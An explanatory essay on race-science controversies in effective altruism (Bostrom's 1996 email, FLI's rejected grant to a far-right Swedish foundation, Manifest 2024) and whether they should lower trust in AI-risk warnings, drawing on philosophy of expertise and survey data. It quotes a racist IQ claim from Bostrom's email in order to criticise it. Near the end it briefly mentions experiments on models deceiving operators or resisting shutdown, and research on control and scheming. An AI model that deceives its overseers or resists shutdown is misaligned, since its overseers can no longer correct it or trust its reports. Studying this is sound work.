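# Race-science controversies in effective altruism and the credibility of AI safety

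## The controversies and their links to AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Many of its members have concluded that this means preventing catastrophes, including one caused by advanced AI. The rationalist community is a movement that overlaps with EA and is centered on the forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area, where writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky first developed many of the arguments about AI risk. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction or permanent loss of control. Plenty of people in AI safety belong to neither movement, but the two supplied much of the field's early money and staff.

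Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is an example of how closely these groups are linked. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical safety work, as well as Lighthaven, a conference venue it rents to outside groups. In 2023 its two biggest funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the pair are a leading funder of AI safety.

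Race science is the claim that racial groups differ innately in intelligence or character. Some proponents call it "human biodiversity", or HBD. Scholars define its scope differently. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) applies the term to any research, sound or not, that people can use to support scientific racism. It also quotes Bird, Jackson and Winston's narrower description of "racial hereditarianism" as the claim that everyday racial categories are biologically meaningful and that gaps in test scores, schooling, income and crime come partly or mainly from genes.

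The American Society of Human Genetics, the main professional body for geneticists in the United States, rejects the premise. In the society's *Statement Regarding Concepts of “Good Genes” and Human Genetics* (2020), its president wrote that humans cannot be divided into biologically distinct races and that claims of genetic superiority have no scientific support. The statement does not mention IQ, but Lala and Feldman discuss it in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024). They report that about 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only 4% between continents, and they reject the inference from IQ gaps to genetic differences between races. One of their arguments is that a trait can look highly heritable when parents pass it on by teaching rather than through genes.

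### Nick Bostrom's 1996 email

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and was still its director when the controversy broke. The institute closed in 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Of the people accused in these controversies, Bostrom is the most closely connected to the origins of the AI risk arguments.

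On 9 January 2023 Bostrom posted one of his old emails with an apology. He had heard that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum about science fiction and future technology, and he wanted to publish the worst of his contributions first. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* reprinted the passage. Bostrom had written in a thread about offensive ways of communicating that he enjoyed repugnant formulations so long as they were logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought true. He wrote that he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, said he might be wrong about the facts, and then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence. He gave no cause for the supposed gap,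 genetic or otherwise.

Nobody disputes that Bostrom wrote the email. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he repudiated it completely, saying that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care sometimes leads to disparities in cognitive capacity. He wrote that the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured giving parents wide choice over the genetic screening of embryos.

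The argument that followed was largely about what Bostrom had not retracted. The Daily Beast noted that he never explicitly apologised for the claim about IQ. A member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, shared the apology under the heading *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* and said that the passage on genes sounded like a dog-whistle. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* called the apology defensive and said that Bostrom had discussed race and intelligence with no sense of where such ideas came from or what they had led to, including some 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes. In the comments below it, a black Nigerian living in Britain took nearly the opposite view, thinking slightly better of Bostrom because he had not professed beliefs he did not hold.

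Both readings have a basis in the text. Bostrom disowned the whole email without saying whether he was rejecting the IQ claim or only the slur and the tone. In the same document, he declined to rule a genetic contribution in or out. Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute, tried to defend him by saying that standards of offensiveness change. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes Linsey McGoey's reply that the problem was the worldview behind the email, not its style.

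The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, responded with a single paragraph condemning Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It opened by asserting that EA rests on the belief that all people count equally. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, objected that this was not a core belief of EA. Some other members thought the statement was panicked or read like public relations, while others defended it. One of the Centre's leaders later apologised for the way it had communicated. The leader explained that staff had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists and had not meant to imply that Bostrom thought people counted unequally, but was still glad that the Centre had said something.

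Oxford's tone, and perhaps its position, changed over the year. In January 2023 the university told The Daily Beast that it was investigating and that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". On 10 August the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that they judged his apology sincere. The source for this finding is Bostrom's own page, which quotes it with an ellipsis in the middle. The quoted part addresses his character and sincerity, but not whether the IQ claim was true or whether he still believed it.

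The controversy is directly linked to AI safety through Bostrom himself. The Forum post *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* argued that the apology had complicated the institute's dealings with the university, its staff and its funders. Inherited intelligence also comes up in one place in Bostrom's work on existential risk. VICE's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* pointed out that he had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became less intelligent. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) Bostrom had added that the trend might not last, or that genetic engineering might outpace it. The lines VICE quotes do not mention race, though critics have called the idea eugenicist.

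### The Future of Life Institute's letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce existential risks, chiefly those from AI and nuclear war. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. On 13 January 2023 Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation and news outlet, reported that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right website. The site has carried Holocaust revisionism and promotes "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups must live in separate territories. In 2022 one of its editors urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent Nazi group.

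The promise became public through a registration file. A county official in Dalarna doubted that the new foundation could operate on its starting capital of about $9,500. Markus Andersson, Nya Dagbladet's editor-in-chief, replied that a large American donor had approved his application, and the foundation gave the county a letter signed by Tegmark. Expo obtained the letter through a public records request and shared a copy with VICE World News, which reported that Tegmark had confirmed the grant and said that FLI would pay once the foundation existed. The county registered the foundation on 20 October 2022.

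FLI agrees that the letter is genuine, and nobody has shown that any money was paid. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step grant process, with a notice of intent at the fourth step, further checks on the recipient at the fifth, and a binding contract only at the sixth. The Swedish proposal reached the fourth step in August 2022 and failed the fifth in November, after FLI found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed ethnopluralism. FLI said that its first screening had classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. Tegmark added that people now make charges of extremism so freely that FLI had treated them as open to question.

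The events between November and January are less clear. When Expo wrote in mid-December, Tegmark denied that FLI had approved a grant to anyone in Scandinavia, and he stopped answering once Expo sent him the letter. FLI later explained that his mother had died on 15 December, the day the questions arrived. His denial is defensible if "approved" means a signed contract, but otherwise it is hard to reconcile with the letter. The evidence for the November rejection is FLI's own statement and a letter from its lawyers, who told Expo that the decision came before any press inquiry.

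Expo also found that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote regularly for Nya Dagbladet. FLI replied that he had never been paid for this work and that the proposal included no money for him. That rebuts the charge that he stood to profit, but the family connection makes FLI's initial vetting harder to excuse, since its president's brother knew the publication as a contributor.

In its first public statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) disputed Expo's description of the foundation as "pro-Nazi". By 18 January, it said that further investigation had only confirmed its decision to reject the proposal, and that it had since learned of still more disturbing material. FLI also objected to VICE World News's report that it had "revoked" a grant agreement, because it had never issued one.

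This controversy is linked to AI safety through FLI, one of the field's best-known institutions, whose president signed the letter himself. Its link to race science is weaker. Neither Expo nor VICE World News reported anyone at FLI making claims about race and intelligence, and FLI described the project as a media project related to its own goals. The documents show that FLI's vetting failed seriously, as FLI concedes, and that FLI was evasive for a month afterwards.

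### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Manifold Markets, which runs such a market, and Manifund, a grantmaking nonprofit, held the 2024 edition at Lighthaven in June. On 16 June the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". It covered both Manifest's guest list and a lawsuit in which the bankruptcy estate of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, sought about $5 million from Lightcone and a related nonprofit. Wilson and Winston grouped both under "TESCREAL", an acronym that the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for seven ideologies, including EA and rationalism.

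The financial half of the article was weaker. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), a hostile account by an attendee, lists the mistakes. Wilson and Winston had called Manifund a prediction market run by Manifold, when it is an independent grant programme. Habryka said that they had also misidentified the registered agent and the parent of the company that owns Lighthaven, and that he had never received their request for comment. He also said that no FTX money had gone into buying the property. The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections, and the corrected article includes his denial. Lightcone did receive FTX grants, which Habryka put at around $4 million, and spent most of the money on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

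None of this affected the guest list, which the organisers had published themselves. It included Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer who had posted white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s and has since apologised for it, and Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who has written a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Quillette defends Anomaly by arguing that he means voluntary choices such as embryo screening, and that the Guardian ignored the difference between these and forced sterilisation.

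The organisers answered in Austin Chen's *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). Chen had chosen about 40 of the 60 or so special guests, looking for people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would appeal to the attendees. He invited Hanania for his public support of prediction markets, despite finding some of his tweets "quite distasteful", and Anomaly after hearing him speak on embryo screening. A co-founder had invited two other guests whom the Guardian criticised, Razib Khan and the physicist Stephen Hsu. Chen defended every invitation. But he also disclosed that the organisers had discussed a couple of months beforehand whether they had invited too many controversial people. They accepted the mix, and he then looked for "warm, kind and gracious" guests to balance it.

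The most detailed testimony from the other side is *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), which a pseudonymous attendee posted to the EA Forum. The attendee called the Guardian article flawed but thought its core claim about the guests was correct, and put eight of the special guests under the "eugenics/HBD label". That count covers both Manifest and LessOnline, a related event at the same venue, so it cannot be compared with the 57 speakers on Manifest's website. It is also the judgement of one person, who disclaimed expertise and chose to leave out both Hsu and the blogger Scott Alexander. The attendee described people using coded talk of "demographics" to test whether strangers were sympathetic, and an afterparty, not part of the programme, at the house of the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin.

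Estimates of how many attendees besides the speakers shared such interests are guesses. In the Forum thread *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, one commenter said that about 600 people came and anyone could buy a ticket, and argued that organisers are more responsible for speakers than for ticket-holders. The commenter would still worry if more than about a tenth of a crowd were people who do harm. Another replied that more than a tenth of those present were probably curious about HBD or would join in discussing it, but advised readers to treat that number with great caution.

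Manifest's connection to AI safety is the loosest of the three. Chen said that no EA funder had sponsored it and guessed that 15 to 25% of attendees identified with EA, though he and his core team did so themselves. In the Forum thread on the Guardian article, a representative of Lighthaven wrote that the venue rents to nearly anyone who pays enough. The representative also called Manifest great and worth subsidising, but said this did not mean endorsing everyone who rents the space. The speakers included Yudkowsky and several other people who work on AI risk. Chen also arranged a debate about pausing AI development between Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Brian Chau, an advocate of faster development whom the Guardian had also criticised. The pseudonymous attendee called rationalists and AI safety people "extremely intertwined" and expected outsiders to connect EA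 with such events whatever they were called.

Some people in the field were already avoiding Manifest. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank commented on Chen's post that it would normally be an obvious event to attend, but that they were staying away because of its "edgy" guests.

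## Whether the controversies count against the AI risk arguments

Critics have concluded from these controversies that warnings about extinction from AI are false, that the people giving them have bad values, or that those people have too much money and influence. Only the first conclusion contradicts the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics who defend that first conclusion mostly give reasons unrelated to race.

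### What the critics claim

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In her WIRED essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) described EA as overwhelmingly white and male and as having "alarming levels of influence". She argued that EA was driving the AI research agenda and had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. The essay appeared before Bostrom posted his old email, so her objection to EA's power did not depend on that controversy.

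In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published their TESCREAL paper about the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform almost any intellectual task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the thesis that the goal of building AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement pursuing AGI, and that talk of safety helps that movement evade accountability.

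*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, outlines how Gebru and Torres link the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton and tried to control who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenicists. They argue that the other six TESCREAL ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism, and point to overlapping membership, shared visions of paradise and apocalypse, racist statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray's work and a preoccupation with IQ.

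Gebru and Torres, the best-known critics of TESCREAL, are closer to Yudkowsky than to AI companies on whether to build AGI. They do not say that AGI would be safe. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose and that developers should build systems for specific uses instead. Torres goes further and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's critique in Asterisk magazine, quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if" if technology keeps developing at its current rate.

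Other critics do reject the risk claim. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected their objections: AI risk researchers believe the industry's hype, fail to explain how AI would cause extinction, assign probabilities without evidence and draw bad analogies with nuclear weapons. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on Bostrom's email. Bristow and colleagues also record a more sweeping claim, citing a 2023 essay by the linguist Emily Bender, that all such concerns about AI risk are fundamentally rooted in eugenics.

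### Rejecting the claim because of the people

AI risk isn't false just because some people who believe in it have racist views or racist friends. That argument, the crudest of those based on the controversies, is guilt by association, and the TESCREAL label shows why it fails. Brennan points out that Gebru and Torres apply the label to both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths. Rejecting each man's view because of the label would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether AGI is dangerous.

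Defenders answer with decoupling, which means judging an idea, or a person's work on one subject, separately from that person's views on other subjects. Austin Chen gave this kind of reason for inviting Richard Hanania to Manifest. Bristow and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, make a similar but more careful case. They say that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together" in a person or a field, and that people should criticise the bad ones and build on the rest. They borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the competing conceptions people have of it. On this view, AI safety is a concept and the TESCREAL picture of AGI's place in history belongs to one conception of it, so a reader can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe.

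Decoupling an argument from its author only works for readers who can evaluate the argument themselves. A computer scientist can do this with an argument about AI, but a reader who cannot follow the argument has only the author's word to go on.

### Descent from eugenics

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which scientists still use. However, an idea can depend on a premise inherited from its origins. One can test for this by identifying the premise and checking whether the conclusion follows without it.

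Bostrom's "dysgenic pressures" are the clearest case, since that fear comes directly from first-wave eugenics. That he lists them as a threat is evidence that Gebru and Torres are right about some of the content. But removing them leaves the other items on the list unchanged, and the argument that people might lose control of an AI does not rely on any claim about birth rates or heredity.

IQ is a harder case because many AI risk arguments involve machines becoming "smarter" than people. Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that the idea of intelligence at the root of the AI safety movement grew out of the ranking of human worth. Some AI risk arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity that could rise far beyond the human range. If no such quantity exists, those arguments need revising, especially the ones for a sudden leap in every ability at once. The basic worry doesn't depend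 on such a quantity, on why human test scores differ, or on racial averages. A system that was better than people at planning, persuading and writing software, and that pursued goals its makers never intended, would be dangerous whether or not those skills have a common cause.

Brennan also disputes that TESCREAL is one ideology. Brennan writes that a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting and free speech, and we call those shared assumptions liberal democracy without supposing that the parties want the same things. Similarly, an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres's explanation of the acronym partly supports this. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that people like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing the movements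 throughout the paper would have been unmanageable. The acronym began as shorthand for overlapping careers and communities, and it describes those well, but the overlap alone cannot show that the argument for AI risk contains a eugenic premise.

### Whose future counts

Existential risk includes ruined prospects as well as extinction, so somebody has to decide what counts as a ruined future. That is how something like dysgenic pressures can end up on a list of existential risks, and it makes the objection to the movement's values a serious one.

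Silva takes up that objection using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as humanity in general. On this account, the AI safety field decides whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the prospect of AI replacing humans as the apex intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

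Silva tested the charge by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

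Part of this gap comes from the method. The models gave each paper a single label, and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination, so a paper about racial harm would normally be labeled "ethics". Another of Silva's results is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the labels. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms, even though some of the others had found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. Silva also reports that companies' safety frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only NVIDIA's and Cohere's stood out for covering discrimination.

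A related complaint is that concern for the far future excuses harm now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that longtermist ethics justifies sacrifices today "in the name of a supposedly greater tomorrow". One of its main examples is Andreessen, who calls deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder". The same ethics can therefore support speeding up AI development as easily as stopping it.

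Brennan replies that nearly everyone who supports climate policy already gives weight to people who do not exist yet, and that large EA funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the dispute is mainly over facts, since anyone who believed that AI might kill everybody within 30 years would worry about it whatever their philosophy. This is right if the risk is substantial. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. At one in a billion, it amounts to eight, and AI risk could be a priority only by counting the enormous number of people who might live later. Brennan says that few people worried about AI hold such a low estimate, so for most of them the values matter less than Torres suggests.

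In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) points out that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, and that ordinary people are entitled to criticise theories that incorporate bad ones. This gives outsiders a strong claim to a say in which risks governments and companies deal with first. It does not make the forecasts wrong, because a group can be a poor choice to decide humanity's priorities and still be right that a machine is dangerous.

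### Whether laypeople should trust the warnings less

Most people cannot check an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. They have to decide whom to believe, and a person's judgement on other subjects is reasonable to consider. This is the only argument from the controversies that bears on how much outsiders should believe, although it concerns the reliability of the people making the claims rather than the claims themselves.

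Anderson offers criteria for judging witnesses that anyone with a high school education and web access could apply. Witnesses should have expertise, be honest and respond to counterarguments. It counts against them if they advance crackpot theories in another field or voluntarily associate with crackpots, such as by publishing their work. Inviting someone to speak at a festival is not very different from publishing their work.

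Anderson adds that only theories the public generally knows to be baseless should count against someone, such as the denial that HIV causes AIDS. It is unclear whether race science meets this test. The American Society of Human Genetics rejects its premise, but we don't know how many laypeople are aware of that. The criteria also apply to individual witnesses, whom the controversies implicate to different degrees. Bostrom asserted a racial gap in IQ in 1996, but in 2023 he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to such gaps. Chen chose Manifest's guests, but hardly anyone believes in AI risk because Chen says so. Tegmark's initial denial about the Swedish grant would count, if at all, against his honesty, which Anderson treats separately.

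In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five things a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He also measures what testimony is worth by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a witness would make a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false.

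Tolerance of race science could lower this ratio. Someone who finds shocking ideas attractive may be more likely to believe in an AI catastrophe even if none is coming, which raises the denominator. Defenders can answer that the same person may be quicker to notice a real danger that respectable people dismiss, which raises the numerator. Whether the ratio falls depends on which effect is larger, and the controversies don't show which one is.

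Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses an existential risk, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, or 31%. If the controversies convince the reader that the ratio is only 2, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. If the warning is worthless, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

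Discrediting the people who warn about AI risk removes support for their claim but is not evidence that AI is safe. To go below an original estimate of 10%, a reader would have to think that these people are more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. But if that estimate also came from listening to the movement, the reader has to reconsider it too.

### Support from outside the movement

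Agreement among many people is weaker evidence than it appears if they all got the idea from the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. The table continues the earlier invented example from a 10% starting point.

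| Witnesses | Combined likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a ratio of 4 | 4 | 31% |
| The same witness and a blind follower | 4 | 31% |
| The same witness and a partly independent one who adds a factor of 2 | 8 | 47% |
| Two fully independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 4 | 16 | 64% |

People in EA and the rationalist community read the same forums and often share funders, so a reader should not count a thousand of them as a thousand independent opinions. But Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

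This is why Hinton and Yoshua Bengio matter so much to the defenders. Both made their names in neural networks before EA existed, and both now warn about losing control of AI. Anderson's scale gives the most weight to leaders of the relevant field, so they rank above Bostrom on how AI works, though building AI is not the same skill as forecasting its effects. They also don't need to have thought of the worry themselves, since Goldman accepts that a second expert adds evidence by examining the first one's reasons and possible objections before agreeing. Bengio did this publicly in a 2024 essay on the arguments against taking AI safety seriously. Bristow and colleagues cite the essay for two central claims of AI safety, that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody has a method for making an AI's goals compatible with humanity's.

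The independence is only partial. Bengio and Tegmark, for example, both helped write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement on research priorities. But even a reader who gave the EA witnesses no weight would still have to consider Hinton and Bengio, and a combined ratio of 4 for those two would bring the invented figure back to 31%.

Financial interests may be a better reason for distrust than race science. Goldman describes a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of existential risk helps AI companies by making their products look powerful, attracting investors and staff, and possibly bringing regulation that hurts smaller rivals. This is a reason to discount what company executives say about the risk, but it applies much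 less to retired or university researchers.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably improve their beliefs by comparing experts in this way. But laypeople don't have to rely on testimony alone. Goldman observes that a claim only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Some claims about AI have moved in this direction. People could once only argue about whether a system would deceive its operators or resist being switched off, but researchers can now run experiments on actual models.

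In Silva's figures from November 2026, about 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, 38% examined the internal workings of models and 21% designed attacks on them. Silva regards this as a weakness, because so few of the papers studied people or systems in use. But it is an advantage for trust, because other researchers can repeat a measurement on a model without knowing or caring what the original author thinks about race.

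Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, the subjects closest to the catastrophes that researchers in the field warn about. The count understates the evidence because it leaves out preprints, workshops and industry reports, where AI companies and outside evaluators publish much of their testing. Still, tests of existing models cannot by themselves establish the probability of extinction. Estimates of that probability depend on judgements about future systems and how people will respond to them, so they are the part of the case that a reader who distrusts the movement's judgement has most reason to discount.

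## What surveys and experiments show

The controversies can only have lowered public trust in AI safety if the public has heard of them, and hardly any Americans have heard of EA. The best evidence comes from Pulse, a survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies EA and the causes it supports. Its second wave surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, race, income, education, region and party.

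### Public awareness

Asking people only whether they have heard of EA is misleading, because many will tick any phrase whose words they recognise. About 8% said they knew of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Pulse therefore also asks people who tick EA and think they understand it to explain it in their own words. An explanation meets the stringent standard if it clearly refers to EA's core ideas or to people associated with the movement, including people known for a scandal. It meets the permissive standard if it only alludes to the ideas. The researchers don't count definitions copied from the internet.

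About 12% of adults claim to have heard of EA. After the second step, the estimate falls to between 1 and 2% on the permissive standard and about 1% on the stringent one. Between 1 and 2% of respondents recognised Nick Bostrom's name, about the same share as recognised a made-up person's. 20% had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 62% of OpenAI. Some people may remember the email without the name, but so few recognise Bostrom that the scandal is unlikely to have changed national opinion.

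Among the few who do know EA, 65 to 70% view it positively and 20 to 28% negatively. On the stringent standard, those few are 1% of 5,600, or about 56 people, so the negative group would be roughly 11 to 16 people. That is too few to separate the effect of one scandal from that of another, or from ordinary disagreement with EA's ideas.

The evidence from the first wave is thin because few respondents knew of EA. Of the 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024, 39 met the stringent standard and another 34 met only the permissive one, according to counts the researchers gave in the comments. *Pulse 2024* reports that nine people alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was, and all nine viewed EA negatively. They made up more than half of the respondents who knew EA and disliked it, so there were at most eight others.

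Rethink Priorities singles out no scandal except FTX in either wave, and does not report that any respondent mentioned racism. Race science may still have bothered some respondents, because the survey asked what EA means, and people can define a movement without saying why they dislike it.

In 2025, among people who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but its cause is unclear. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the first wave, notes that people who cited the fraud may already have disliked EA and welcomed a concrete example. The same could be true of people who cite Bostrom's email.

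Pulse also showed a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. The description named AI among the risks the movement works on. In 2025, 57% responded positively, down from 64% in 2024, and 7% responded negatively. A scandal within EA is unlikely to explain the drop, since these respondents didn't know about the movement. Black and Hispanic respondents liked the ideas more than the overall population did, though the description left out the movement's history.

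### AI safety under its own name

Most people who have an opinion about AI risk did not knowingly get it from EA. In the 2024 wave, Rethink Priorities asked people about three positions. Respondents agreed most with the view that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity and calls for research, regulation or even a pause. They also agreed that bias and privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms, and they tended to disagree with developing AI as fast as possible.

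People who agreed with the second position, which is close to that of AI safety's critics, were more likely to agree with the first as well (a correlation of 0.49), even though the two appear to conflict. The public seems to be concerned about AI in general and not to have taken sides in the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. Support for the ethics position was about the same in every racial group, but only white respondents reliably preferred the position on catastrophic risk to it. The public ranked AI risk in the bottom half of ten causes by importance.

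Worry about AI has also grown. The share of adults who said they did not worry at all fell from 27% in April 2023 to 19% in the summer of 2024, while the share who worried a lot rose from 7% to 11%. Of the three main controversies, only the one over Manifest arose during this period, because Bostrom's email and the Future of Life Institute's letter had become public before the first survey. Worry rose despite the bad publicity, but it might have risen faster without it.

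In separate pilot studies, Rethink Priorities tested whether people react differently to the names and descriptions the movement uses. Only one study compared AI safety with EA and longtermism. About 1,200 British adults saw each name with a description and rated it on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". The table gives the scores the researchers quoted in the comments. The last column estimates the percentage of people who would rate AI safety higher if they had to choose, so 50% would mean no difference.

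| Name | Average score | Would prefer AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

EA scored about the same as effective giving and slightly below AI safety. Longtermism was the outlier, with the lowest score. It also came last in a study of about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw the term, its description or both. A third study, of about 1,400 Americans, compared milder and more controversial descriptions of the same causes. For AI, the milder description was about making it safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. The controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but the differences were largest for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds.

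The researchers also posted questions about the results on Manifold, the prediction market whose company helped run Manifest. Traders got four of the six questions wrong, including whether the British would like effective giving more than AI safety, which they gave a 72% chance. This is a reason to be careful with the movement's own guesses about how outsiders see it.

These were pilots, and the researchers warned against relying heavily on them. Each British respondent rated every item, which encourages comparison, so the scores don't show how someone would react to one name alone. Donors on Manifund and Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and both have a stake in how the public sees these causes. The results suggest that people can like AI safety without liking the labels associated with it. However, EA's lower score is weak evidence that scandal hurt it if the British know as little about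 the movement as Americans do.

None of the three studies gave participants information about who works on AI safety or what those people had done. To measure how much harm a discredited messenger does, researchers would have to show people the same warning about AI and vary only what they learn about the person giving it. Ratings of a name are a poor substitute, because someone can like the phrase "AI safety" and still distrust a particular advocate.

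### Students, policymakers and insiders

National opinion matters less to AI safety than the opinions of a few small groups: legislators and their staff, journalists, and the students and researchers the field wants to recruit. A national survey reaches few of them. The United States has about 260 million adults and 535 members of Congress, so a random sample of 5,600 adults would include a member of Congress about once in every 87 surveys. These groups are also more likely to have heard of the controversies. Rethink Priorities said its work at elite American universities suggested average awareness of EA there could be above 10%, several times the national figure. When a commenter asked for results on people in technology and policy, the researchers replied that such small groups need separate surveys.

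The nearest such surveys date from the months after FTX collapsed in November 2022. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up from mid-2023, collects several. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed university students and found 233 who had encountered EA. Only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they said what EA was or where they had heard of it. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers brought up FTX, both to say they had seen no effect, though one thought that might change in the autumn.

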